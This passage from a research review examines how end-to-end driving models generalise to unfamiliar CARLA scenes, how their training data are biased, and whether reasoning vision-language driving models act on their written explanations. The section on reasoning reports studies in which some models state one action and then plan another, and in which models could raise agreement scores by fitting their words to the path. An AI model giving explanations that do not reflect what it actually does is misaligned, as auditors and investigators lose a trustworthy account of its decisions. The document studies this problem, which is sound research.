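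PlanT 2.0 also brakes for a parked car before that car starts moving. In one CARLA scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the car PlanT 2.0 is driving. The model has to predict the next two seconds, so training rewards it for slowing down early, and it can recognise the scene because no other scene has the same arrangement of parked cars. But CARLA uses the approaching car's speed to decide when the parked car pulls out. If the model brakes early, the parked car stays put for longer, and the model gets closer to it than the expert ever did. When the gap is less than 6 metres, the model plans to drive on at 36 km/h, which leads to a collision.

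PlanT 2.0 does not take its own speed as an input. Gerstenecker and colleagues left it out because, in preliminary experiments, causal confusion outweighed the benefit, but the network seems to use the speed limit as a substitute. When they raised the speed limit in its input from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h, the planned stopping point moved closer to a crossing pedestrian. They attribute this to the network treating a high limit as a sign that the car is moving fast and needs more distance to brake. If the car is actually moving slowly, it may stop braking or even accelerate to match the usual pattern.

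Most of these tests used a few scenes that the researchers chose. They show that the planner can behave in these ways, but not how often it does so on ordinary routes.

### A town left out of training

Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested PlanT 2.0 on 20 long routes through Town13, a large CARLA map. When they retrained the model without any data from that town, its normalised driving score, which corrects for penalties piling up on long routes, fell from 28.6 to 13.4.

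The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the first version was trained on data from the test town, and the other is that its training data were more varied. Town13 supplied almost 40% of the samples, and the researchers replaced these with repeated samples from the other towns to keep the dataset the same size. The experiment therefore changed both things at once and can't separate their effects. Leaving out an equal share of data from the other towns would help separate them.

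The planner still completed 83.4% of the route, down from 90.6%, so most of the loss must come from additional infractions. PlanT 2.0 receives no images, so it cannot have memorised what Town13's buildings look like, though it could have learned the shapes of its roads. Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger relative drop in score for TFv6, their successor to TransFuser++, from 14.65 with Town13 in its training data to 4.04 without. TFv6 uses cameras, a laser scanner and radar.

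### One hundred pairs of drives

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) extended the method from edited inputs to complete drives. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes in Town13, with routes averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road. The other has the same location and traffic settings but adds or changes something, based on one of 17 new scenario classes. They tested seven models with three runs each.

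The seven models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes, from a mean of about 63% to 48%. The researchers also extended the rule-based expert to handle the new situations, and this version's success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so nearly all the new routes are solvable.

For a closer analysis, the researchers grouped the scenario classes into four categories and focused on the four strongest models. HiP-AD uses six cameras, SimLingo uses one camera and builds on a language model, TransFuser++ combines a camera with a laser scanner, and PlanT 2.0 receives object positions. The table gives the percentage change in the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate. This mean is zero whenever the success rate is zero.

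| What the new route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | −46.6 | −64.2 | −43.9 | −59.7 | −53.6 |
| Steering round unfamiliar obstacles | −27.1 | −32.2 | −30.6 | −44.4 | −33.6 |
| Braking for unfamiliar objects | −5.6 | −9.0 | −7.8 | −6.2 | −7.2 |
| Ignoring distractions | +4.1 | −5.9 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −4.4 |

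Percentage changes are misleading for the weaker models because their scores start so low. UniAD's score for steering round unfamiliar obstacles, for example, rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13.

The categories are also hard to compare. In the braking category, an animal crosses where a pedestrian had crossed, so the task is the same and only the appearance changes. In the behaviour category, a route with a blocked road is matched with the same road with nothing on it. The fall of 53.6% therefore combines the effects of unfamiliarity and a harder task. It still shows that the models lack these behaviours, since the expert program manages them, but not that unfamiliarity harms behaviour seven times as much as braking.

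### A printed road, missing cones and people in the lane

In the wall scenario, a large wall blocks the road for 60 seconds and then disappears, so the car should stop and wait. In four out of five cases, the wall shows a full-size photograph of a road. All four models scored about 100 without the wall and 0 with it. In one drive, SimLingo planned its path along the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle in the photograph.

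The deliberately deceptive photograph can't fully explain the failures, because the score of zero includes the case with a plain brick wall. TransFuser++ also failed, even though its laser scanner measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road instead, TransFuser++ had the smallest fall, 26.7%, and PlanT 2.0 the largest, 69.5%.

Complete drives through the construction scenes confirm what the edited inputs had suggested. With the cones gone but the large warning sign still there, PlanT 2.0's score dropped from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead. Removing it cut TransFuser++'s score from 33.15 to 0 and SimLingo's from 75.74 to 56.12. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ had learned the shape of the standard construction site in the laser scan. The exact scores deserve little weight because the 100 pairs cover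 17 classes, an average of about six per class, and these results come from only some of those. Together, though, the tests show that removing one usual item can stop a model from avoiding something that still blocks the lane.

The third case puts a small group of pedestrians in the car's lane, walking ahead of it. The car should follow slowly or overtake with enough room. The models often came too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo's score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, with collisions in 87% of the drives. It planned to slow down, but not enough to avoid the pedestrians, and its explanations often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed results.

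### Where the models coped

The models responded to many unfamiliar objects that called for braking. They yielded fairly reliably to some of the new animals, although none had appeared in CARLA's standard scenes. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to place its "pedestrian" box around the animal's legs. So the networks had learned a category broader than the handful of human figures in their training data, but narrower than all living things in the road.

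Stickers, snow or other damage on stop signs did not affect three of the four models. SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of the drives because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises, not because it missed the signs. In other drives in this category, a car ahead braked hard without brake lights, or an ordinary car took the right of way in place of an emergency vehicle. The ordinary car caused noticeably more collisions for SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, whose training data showed only emergency vehicles breaking right-of-way rules.

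Distractions did little harm either. They included crowds on the pavement, a construction site beside the road, and a picture of a running child on a bus stop. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower on these routes, while the other two models kept their usual speed. PlanT 2.0 also made a wide detour around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way.

Success at braking is the more informative of these results. A model that did not react to anything unfamiliar would do well at ignoring distractions and badly at avoiding new obstacles, which is roughly how TransFuser++ and HiP-AD perform in those two categories. But such a model would not brake for a zebra, so some of what these models learned about stopping must carry over to new objects. Much less of what they learned about going round obstacles carries over. One likely reason is that braking is the same action whatever is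 in the way, while a detour depends on the obstacle's size and position. PlanT 2.0, for example, could not plan a sharper lane change when the researchers moved it closer to an obstacle, because the expert had always changed lanes in much the same way.

### Newer models and narrower gaps

Later models score higher, but they still succeed less often on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates of 95.0% on familiar routes and 75.0% on changed routes for BridgeDrive, 93.3% and 70.7% for TFv6, and 83.3% and 68.7% for BevAD.

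Bulat and colleagues vary one quantity in small steps, rather than comparing only two conditions, to find the point where the car's behaviour changes. In one of their CARLA scenes, the car has to drive between two parked cars, and the gap shrinks in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The car is 1.84 metres wide, and the four narrowest gaps are too narrow to pass safely. Each system made three runs at each gap width. In the 12 runs at the four narrowest gaps, TransFuser++ and TFv6 stopped every time and HiP-AD stopped 11 times. SimLingo and BridgeDrive never stopped, and hit the parked cars every time.

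This result qualifies one of Fail2Drive's conclusions, that models fail to learn "the fundamental concepts of free and occupied space". TransFuser++ can detect that a gap between two parked cars is too narrow, even though it drives into a brick wall. Whether it treats space as occupied seems to depend on what is in it. The models that stopped at a closed gap still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic when turning left, so stopping in the first case doesn't imply caution elsewhere.

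The driving score can hide such differences. On the four impassable gaps, SimLingo averaged 52.2, while TFv6, which stopped correctly, averaged 39.1. A car that forces its way through loses points for the collision but gains them for getting further along the route. Fail2Drive avoids this problem at its blocked roads by removing the obstacle after a minute, so a car that waits can finish.

### Artificial streets and a scripted teacher

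CARLA's images are artificial, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads. But image quality probably isn't the main cause of the failures, because many of the new obstacles come from the same collection of digital objects as CARLA's usual ones, and PlanT 2.0 does not use images.

The narrowness of the training data is a more serious limit. CARLA's standard scenes contain few kinds of obstacle in a few fixed arrangements, so "go round the cones" fits the recordings as well as "go round whatever blocks the lane". A large fleet's recordings would include many more kinds of roadworks, so the cone rule would fail more often during training. The experiments show that networks learn such rules when the rules fit the training data, but not how much variety in the data would prevent this.

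Some failures come from the scripted expert. It leaves little space when passing obstacles, so a small error in imitating it can scrape the side of the car. The expert also never crashes in the recordings, so PlanT 2.0 has no example of what to do after a collision and often keeps accelerating. Human drivers vary more, which would make some of these cues weaker. But they also usually pull out only when the road is clear, so a network trained on human driving could still learn to rely on the car's angle.

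Bulat and colleagues criticise using the expert to check whether a scene is solvable. In one of their scenes, the expert hit a vending machine in every run even though there was room to pass. The check can therefore reject a solvable scene. This problem matters little for Fail2Drive's results, since its expert succeeded on nearly all routes.

### Perception or planning

PlanT 2.0 has no cameras, so poor visual perception does not explain why it drives into a warning sign when the cones are missing. Its performance also fell more than that of the three sensor-based models when steering round unfamiliar obstacles. *Bench2Drive-Plan* likewise found accident and construction scenes hard for most planners across the types it tested, including types that receive the true positions of objects. Better object detection alone would evidently not be enough to handle these scenes.

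PlanT 2.0 does not receive every object in the scene, so "perfect object positions" overstates its input. According to the technical appendix on PlanT 2.0, the input includes static objects only if they belong to a construction scene, and pedestrians only while they are moving. Fail2Drive used the model's original evaluation code and does not mention changing these rules. If they still applied, hay bales and walls may never have appeared in the model's list of objects, and pedestrians would have disappeared from it whenever they stopped. Those failures would then be weak evidence about planning. The cases with missing cones are better evidence because the warning sign belongs to a construction scene, and so are the cases with trucks and vans, which the planner receives as vehicles.

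There is evidence that the models with sensors fail at both perception and planning. At one blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to drive at full speed. In another scene, its laser scan clearly showed an obstacle, but the network drew no box around it. Perception errors did not always cause a crash. When parked cars stood at unusual angles, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often drew them at the standard angle but sometimes got past them anyway.

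Repairing detection and planning separately gives a rough idea of where each one matters. *AutoAgent0* (2026) leaves the driving network unchanged and adds a separate detection system, a rule-based check of each planned path, and a recovery planner that proposes other manoeuvres when the check rejects the network's plans. All three driving networks tested, including UniAD and BridgeDrive, then had higher success rates on both the familiar and the changed routes of Fail2Drive, mainly because they avoided collisions. The improved detection mainly helped with pedestrians and animals that the driving network had missed, while the recovery planner brought the largest gains in the behaviour category. The researchers had also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so part of the improvement may come from additional training data. In some cases the system avoided a collision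 but stopped, because it found no acceptable way past the obstacle.

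## Whether models that reason in words understand the scene better

Most of the images and text that a vision-language-action model first learns from have nothing to do with driving. Many of these models write a few sentences about the scene before they output a path. Their developers hope this will help in rare situations, where the model has few examples to imitate.

One argument for models that reason in words is that they can draw on general knowledge from text. A network trained only on driving may never have seen a child run after a ball, but books and websites often describe it. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore predicts that a system capable of reasoning will slow down as soon as it sees the ball.

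The other argument, from NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), is that written reasons would let a model compare outcomes before it acts, let people or other programs check its decisions, and give developers something else to reward in training. NVIDIA argues that models trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations because examples are sparse and "causal understanding is limited".

Alpamayo-R1 takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation that links something in the scene to a driving decision, and then produces a path of about six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video clips with explanations written partly by people and partly by another AI model. That model had to choose the causes from the two seconds before the decision, so that an explanation couldn't cite an event the driver had not yet seen. It then used the six seconds after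 the decision to determine what the driver did.

NVIDIA compared this model with a version fine-tuned on the same clips without explanations. On difficult recorded scenes, the average error of the best of six proposed paths fell from 0.99 metres without explanations to 0.87 metres with them. In 75 closed-loop simulations of 20 seconds each, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% (±3) to 11% (±2). The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one of the 75 simulations.

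These results are about the quality of the driving. Suppose a model approaches the pedestrian crossing from the earlier example, writes that it will slow down because someone is crossing, and brakes. The sentence may be true without having caused the braking, since the network could have planned the same path from the car's existing deceleration. Even if the sentence did cause the braking, the car might drive no better overall than one whose model writes nothing. Separate tests are therefore needed for whether the sentence is true, whether it caused the braking, and whether writing it improves the driving.

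### Whether the words are true

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked 12 models questions about driving scenes, then repeated them with damaged or completely black images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving. Guessing among the three options would score about 33%, and people shown normal images scored 93%.

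| Model | Normal images | Black images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |

A model can guess some answers from the question, which specifies the camera and the object's position in the image. On open-ended questions about what will happen and what to do, GPT-4o scored about 95% as high with black images as with the original ones. Another language model graded the answers, and advice such as keeping a safe distance sounds sensible in almost any scene.

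The test shows that a plausible description of a scene is poor evidence that the model has seen it. It does not show that models ignore images when they have them, since three of the models in the table lost 20 points or more without images. When the question mentioned the damage to the image, most models gave fewer correct answers, partly because some reasonably replied that they could not tell. The models tested are now old.

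*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which things in a scene matter. In the paper's example, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian stands near the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The light is affecting the car now, the pedestrian would affect it if they stepped out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of such questions correctly. Guessing would score about 46% given the mix of question types, and four models scored lower than that.

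Ten of the 13 models were built for driving. Chembu and colleagues could compare some of them with a general-purpose model that shares the same language network. In these comparisons, the driving model scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower. This weakens the argument from general knowledge, because training a model to drive can evidently reduce its general knowledge. The answer key is also imperfect. An AI model drafted the description of causes in each scene, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the drafts.

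### Whether the words move the car

Chembu and colleagues also asked models to plan a path as if something in the scene had been different, such as the light being red. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan more accurate paths. The researchers tested so few models that they could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but others have compared models' words and paths scene by scene.

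For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), Wagner, Taş and colleagues recorded 1,000 unusual scenarios, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. A program extracted the planned steering and speed changes from each model's written reasoning and compared them with the path the model produced. In one case, a model wrote that it would slow down and steer slightly left because part of its lane was closed, but its path went straight on at the same speed.

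Wagner and colleagues also used a simple vehicle model to simulate the stated actions, and scored both paths from 0 to 10. A crash scores 0. A reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction scores up to 4, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores up to 7, and a path like the expert's scores up to 10.

| Model | Scenes where words and path fully agree (%) | Score of the model's path | Score of its stated actions |
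| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 28.6 | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39.1 | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9 | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0 | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3 | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5 | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7 | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4 | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7 | 3.57 | 3.89 |

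The first four models are specialised for driving, the next three for robotics and other physical tasks, and the last three are general-purpose. The newer general-purpose models also follow the pattern, though the table does not include their makers' most capable models.

For eight of the ten models, the stated actions scored higher than the path. The gain was largest for Molmo2-ER, which had the worst paths, and was within the variation between runs for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. For the other two, NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which planned the best paths, the path scored higher than the stated actions. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is usually right and that the models fail to carry it out. But the stated actions were good only by comparison with the paths, some of which were very poor. The human driver's own actions, carried out by the same vehicle model, scored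 5.93, well above any model's stated actions.

The words could still have influence despite the disagreement, so Wagner and colleagues also removed them. This changed the four driving models' scores by between −0.06 and +0.16. When they made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense, the paths got only moderately worse. Both models have a separate part that produces the path and can use the image features without going through the text. In OneVL, the text cannot affect the path, because the model plans from internal features that it computes before writing anything.

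Earlier experiments with a smaller model suggest the same. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. The model received its speed, past positions and navigation goal as text. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and cover only three seconds of driving.

| What the model had | Open loop | Closed loop |
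| --- | --- | --- |
| Images, text inputs and written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Text inputs only, no images or reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning, no text inputs | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| As in the first row, but with a contradictory decision inserted into the reasoning | 92.4 | 92.2 |

This resembles VAD's result on nuScenes with blank images. A model can predict three seconds of mostly ordinary driving without relying much on either the images or its own reasoning, so the test may exaggerate the problem. Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which Song and colleagues mirrored the car's past sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the model wrote correct reasons for turning one way and then planned a turn the other way.

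They also tested GPT-4o, a much larger model, by adding a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed. The end of GPT-4o's planned path moved by 2.55 metres on average, about 1.35 times as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. It is reasonable for a planner to use its speed reading, but there is no good reason for it to amplify an error in that reading.

The two groups draw different lessons about inspecting driving models. Song and colleagues warn that the explanations can mislead. Wagner and colleagues call them "a more trustworthy audit surface than commonly assumed", because they describe better actions than the car takes. But a crash investigator needs to know why the car took its path, and can't learn that from a better plan the car never followed.

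### Training a model to ask "what if"

Some developers train models to generate counterfactual reasoning before an action, such as whether a crash would have happened if the car ahead had not braked. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tests what this adds. Oh and Lee collected 8,005 dashcam videos, some with accidents and some without, and fine-tuned two versions each of five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Both versions output whether there is an accident, whether their own car is involved, a description of the scene, and a decision to stop, decelerate or keep going. One version also generates a what-if question and its answer just before the decision.

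The what-if versions of all five models got more of the "stop" cases right, by 5.8 to 24.0 percentage points, and fewer of the "keep going" cases. The change was largest for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Correct decision | Without what-ifs (% right) | With what-ifs (% right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 21.7 | 45.7 |
| Decelerate | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Keep going | 59.3 | 45.1 |

The correct action is to keep going in half of the test videos, and each of the other two actions is correct in a quarter. Overall accuracy therefore fell slightly, from 44.6% to 43.2%, as the model became more cautious. Always answering "keep going" would have scored 50%. On ordinary videos without accidents, the what-if version chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the other version. Missing a necessary stop may be worse than braking needlessly, but a car that braked in two thirds of ordinary scenes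 would also be dangerous.

The extra caution did not come from relying more on the part of the image that showed the danger. Oh and Lee estimated which parts of the image each model relied on as it wrote its decision. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the overlap with the object that caused the accident was 19.8% without what-ifs and 19.9% with them. Oh and Lee then hid different parts of the video. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause of the accident was hidden. The what-if version of the Qwen model changed its decision in 52% of cases with the cause hidden, 55% with an irrelevant object hidden, and 52% with a piece of background hidden. These high rates suggest that its decisions were generally unstable. The three conditions did not include a repeat on unaltered videos, which would show how often its decisions change by chance.

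The what-if version correctly reported 75.6% of accidents, compared with 60.9% for the other version, but it was right about only 32.6% of the videos without an accident, compared with 49.4%. It gives this answer before writing any what-if, so this part of the shift must come from the training or the instructions, not from the reasoning it writes about that scene.

The shift towards caution also appeared in a separate test on everyday driving. With counterfactual training, 3.1% of planned paths moved at least 0.3 metres sideways, compared with 8.9% without it. Where the recorded driver had made such a move, the shares were 6.0% and 17.9%. Some of the gains reported for counterfactual reasoning on a benchmark with as much straight driving as nuScenes may therefore come from a tendency to plan fewer sideways moves.

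These models are small, and Oh and Lee say their findings may not apply to closed or specialised ones. The training labels came from a larger Qwen model, and a human check of 100 examples found serious errors or invented objects in 14. On the other 86, four of the five models still got more "stop" cases right with what-ifs, though very few of these examples called for stopping.

### Tying the path to the words

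Developers can reward a model for doing what it writes. NVIDIA tried this with a small version of Alpamayo-R1, using reinforcement learning after the usual training on examples. The company gave separate rewards for explanations that another AI model graded highly, for agreement between the explanation and the path, and for safe paths.

| Rewards used | Explanation grade (0–5) | Agreement of words and path (0–1) | Path error (m) | Close encounters (%) |
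| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| Explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| Explanation and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| Explanation, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only the explanations improved them but made them match the path less closely. Adding the agreement reward fixed this and reduced the path error. At a stop sign, the earlier model wrote that it would stop and then accelerate, but it stopped halfway and never set off again. The model trained with these rewards completed the manoeuvre. This is the best evidence here that training can usefully align a model's words with its path.

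However, agreement alone did not make the driving safer. Close encounters fell substantially only when NVIDIA rewarded safety directly. A model can also increase agreement by changing its words to fit the path it was going to take anyway, and the agreement score does not distinguish this from a path that follows the words. High agreement on NVIDIA's own data also does not guarantee high agreement elsewhere. In Wagner and colleagues' unusual scenes, which were scored with a different method, on average 61% of the individual actions stated by Alpamayo 1.5 and 56% of those stated by Alpamayo 2 matched the model's path.

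Words are also too vague to determine a path. "Slow down for the car ahead", for example, does not specify how much to slow down. Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* that the same explanation can be correct for two scenes that need different speeds, and that using one scene's speed in the other can cause a collision.

Their model, GroundAct, therefore gives each important object it mentions a pointer to the network's internal record of that object, which includes information about its position and movement. A separate step uses these records to predict how much space the planned path will leave, and corrects the path if it predicts an overlap. The initial plan still draws on the whole scene, so the pointers affect only the correction. But the link is explicit, so a tester can remove a pointer or aim it at a different object and see whether the path changes.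 Cho and colleagues report that GroundAct, with 3.9 billion parameters, is competitive with a 34-billion-parameter NVIDIA model.

### Whether the driving is better

On Wagner and colleagues' unusual scenes, three of the four driving models that reason in words scored higher than all three that do not. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below the 3.52 of the best model that does not reason. Alpamayo 2, which does reason, scored 5.06. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Alpamayo 2 did equally well without its verbal reasoning, so its advantage must come mostly from something else.

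Building a driving model on a language model does not reliably help it handle unfamiliar situations either. On Gerstenecker and colleagues' changed routes, the success rate fell by 30.6% for SimLingo and 11.5% for Orion, both of which build on language models. The average model's drop was between the two.

NVIDIA's comparison is fairer because both versions of its model trained on the same clips. The version with explanations left the road less often. This can be consistent with Wagner and colleagues' finding that removing the words makes little difference. Learning to explain a decision may force the network to pick out relevant parts of the scene, much as learning to estimate speed from images helped Codevilla and colleagues' network. Those features could then improve the path even if the finished sentences have no effect on it. But Wagner and colleagues tested later Alpamayo models, and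 only in open loop. Running Alpamayo-R1 through the same 75 simulations with its words hidden from the path-producing part would show whether the gain comes from learning to write explanations or from using them while driving.

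## What the training data contain and what more data changes

A driving model of any form can learn only from the recordings it is trained on. Most of these show ordinary driving, but in some the expert reacts to things the model cannot see. Certain people and places hardly appear in the recordings. More data helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

### How rare the difficult moments are

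In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of everyday driving is difficult, using 6,391,012 miles of recent logs from Waymo. A program searched the logs for situations such as an animal on the road, a cyclist losing control or a street closed by roadworks. It flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the total. The figure depends on Waymo's list of situations and on what its software can recognise, so it is only a rough guide.

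Simple manoeuvres also dominate the training data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used up to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries. Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. Similarly, straight driving makes up about three quarters of nuScenes.

An average loss can hide complete failure on such a small share. Suppose a model trains on a million frames, of which 300, or 0.03%, show a rare danger. Its path is off by 0.5 metres on the ordinary frames and by 10 metres on the rare ones. The average error is

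$$0.9997 \times 0.5 + 0.0003 \times 10 \approx 0.503 \text{ metres}$$

The failures add only 3 millimetres to the average error. Reducing the error on all 300 to 0.5 metres would lower the average by slightly less than that, while a 1% improvement on the ordinary frames would lower it by 5 millimetres. Training can therefore reduce the average more by slightly improving lane keeping than by learning to handle the dangers. Squaring the errors, as some losses do, raises the rare frames' share of the total from 0.6% to about 11%.

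The obvious remedy is to collect more examples of rare situations. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried this with recordings from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They sorted two million driving examples into 23 types, picked two on which their model did badly, and added examples of those types while keeping the total constant. For lane changes towards a side road, going from 4,972 to 21,836 examples cut the average error from 0.788 to 0.529. For moving from a side road onto a main road, going from 643 to 2,569 examples cut it from 0.786 to 0.593, although this type still made up only 0.13% of the training set. These are large gains for little data, but the errors were measured open-loop, and the developers already knew about both weaknesses.

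Gains look smaller when people judge the plans. For each rare scene in WOD-E2E, trained raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model's plan gets the score of the path it stays close to, with a minimum of 4. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the rare scenes, its average score rose only from 7.14 to 7.22. Across 19 models that other teams submitted, displacement error and these ratings agreed only mildly, so the choice of measure may explain part of the difference.

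### Counting rare frames more heavily

Developers can also keep the recordings unchanged and give rare frames more weight in the loss. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) tested a common version of this on TransFuser++ in CARLA. The model picks a target speed from eight classes, and each class normally gets a weight inversely proportional to its frequency. Zero speed is the most common class, so its weight was 0.29, compared with 4.76 for 16 metres per second. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85, averaged over three training runs.

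They attribute this to the zero-speed class combining many nearly identical frames of waiting at red lights with a few crucial frames of braking for pedestrians. A low weight on the class reduces the penalty for mistakes on both kinds of frame, so the model can skip short braking phases with little increase in training loss. Wen and colleagues' weighting against the copycat problem avoids this because it weights frames by changes in the expert's action rather than by class.

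Zimmerlin and colleagues used a similar idea to discard data. They kept every frame in which the target speed or the direction of the path changed noticeably from the previous frame, plus a random sample of the rest, which removed 49% of the frames. After training with twice as many passes through the smaller set, the model scored 5.6 on CARLA's official test routes, compared with 5.2 after training on the full set. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the result suggests that nearly half the frames had added very little.

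### An expert who sees too much

PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert used to train many CARLA models, receives the position of every pedestrian, including those hidden behind parked cars. By default it slows down before a hidden pedestrian steps out. Zimmerlin and colleagues changed it to brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about 4 metres from the pedestrian, who was easier to see by then. Models trained on the later-braking expert hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the expert itself hit pedestrians at the same rate as before.

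Suppose, for example, that the expert passes a parked van 100 times, and a pedestrian is hidden behind it on five of those occasions. The expert brakes on those five, but the camera images show no sign of the pedestrian. At best, a network can learn that drivers brake here 5% of the time, in which case it will usually carry on. It may instead rely on an incidental detail of the five scenes, such as the colour of the van. Spencer and colleagues concede that even unlimited recordings would not help in this situation.

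The early braking also means that the network has no example of someone appearing in front of a fast-moving car, because the expert has already slowed down by the time the pedestrian comes into view. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a night-time collision of this sort. The headlights lit up the pedestrian a few frames before the impact, and the model did not brake in time.

In LEAD, Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the expert around what the learner can observe. The new expert ignores pedestrians and traffic lights outside the camera's view. It also drives more cautiously where a learner has to estimate information that the expert gets exactly from the simulator. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby even when no collision is certain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when turning across their path.

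They then trained TransFuser++ on equal amounts of driving from the old expert and the new one, three times each.

| | Old expert | New expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner's driving score, routes of about 2 km | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 34.1 ± 1.5 |
| Learner's driving score, Bench2Drive | 83.6 ± 0.3 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Expert's own driving score, routes of about 2 km | 73 | 73 |
| Expert's own driving score, Bench2Drive | 97.0 | 96.8 |

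The new expert drove no better than the old one by these scores, so the learner's gain must come from demonstrations that were easier to copy. The gain is far larger on the long routes, where a car has more chances to go wrong and each infraction multiplies the penalty. The researchers simultaneously changed what the expert sees and how cautiously it drives, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

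Human drivers cannot see through parked vans, so recordings of their driving should contain less of this problem, though people also act on sounds and local knowledge that cameras miss. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrations. When they added CARLA scenes to the real recordings for NAVSIM, they avoided mixing human and simulated driving by using the simulator's labels for objects and roads but not its expert's paths. The score rose from 85.4 to 86.4.

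### Missing people and places

Even a large fleet records some conditions far more than others. Naumann and colleagues report that 84% of the driving in NVIDIA's dataset is in daylight, 9% is at night, 5% is on roads covered by snow or ice, and 4% is on rural roads. They deliberately matched this mix to real-world driving, which is sensible for measuring average performance but gives a model few examples of snowy rural roads at night.

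Simulated data have similar gaps. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) note in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that one situation appears only six times in CARLA's widely used training routes, while others appear 40 times. They also found errors in Bench2Drive's training data. In all but two towns, parked vehicles have no labels. A planner trained on such labels could learn to separate parked cars from moving ones based on something unrelated to how the cars look or behave.

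Tests of whether systems recognise some people less reliably than others have mostly examined pedestrian detectors, not whole driving models. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first released in 2023 by Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. The detectors missed a 20.14% higher proportion of children than of adults. An early version also reported a 7.52% difference in accuracy between people with light and dark skin, while the later version stresses age.

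Part of the age gap may arise because children take up less of the image, rather than because of the training data. It is also unclear how the gap affects a car's behaviour, because an end-to-end model's plan need not depend on what its detector finds. A direct test would replace an adult with a child at the same spot in a simulator and compare when the car brakes.

### How far more recordings go

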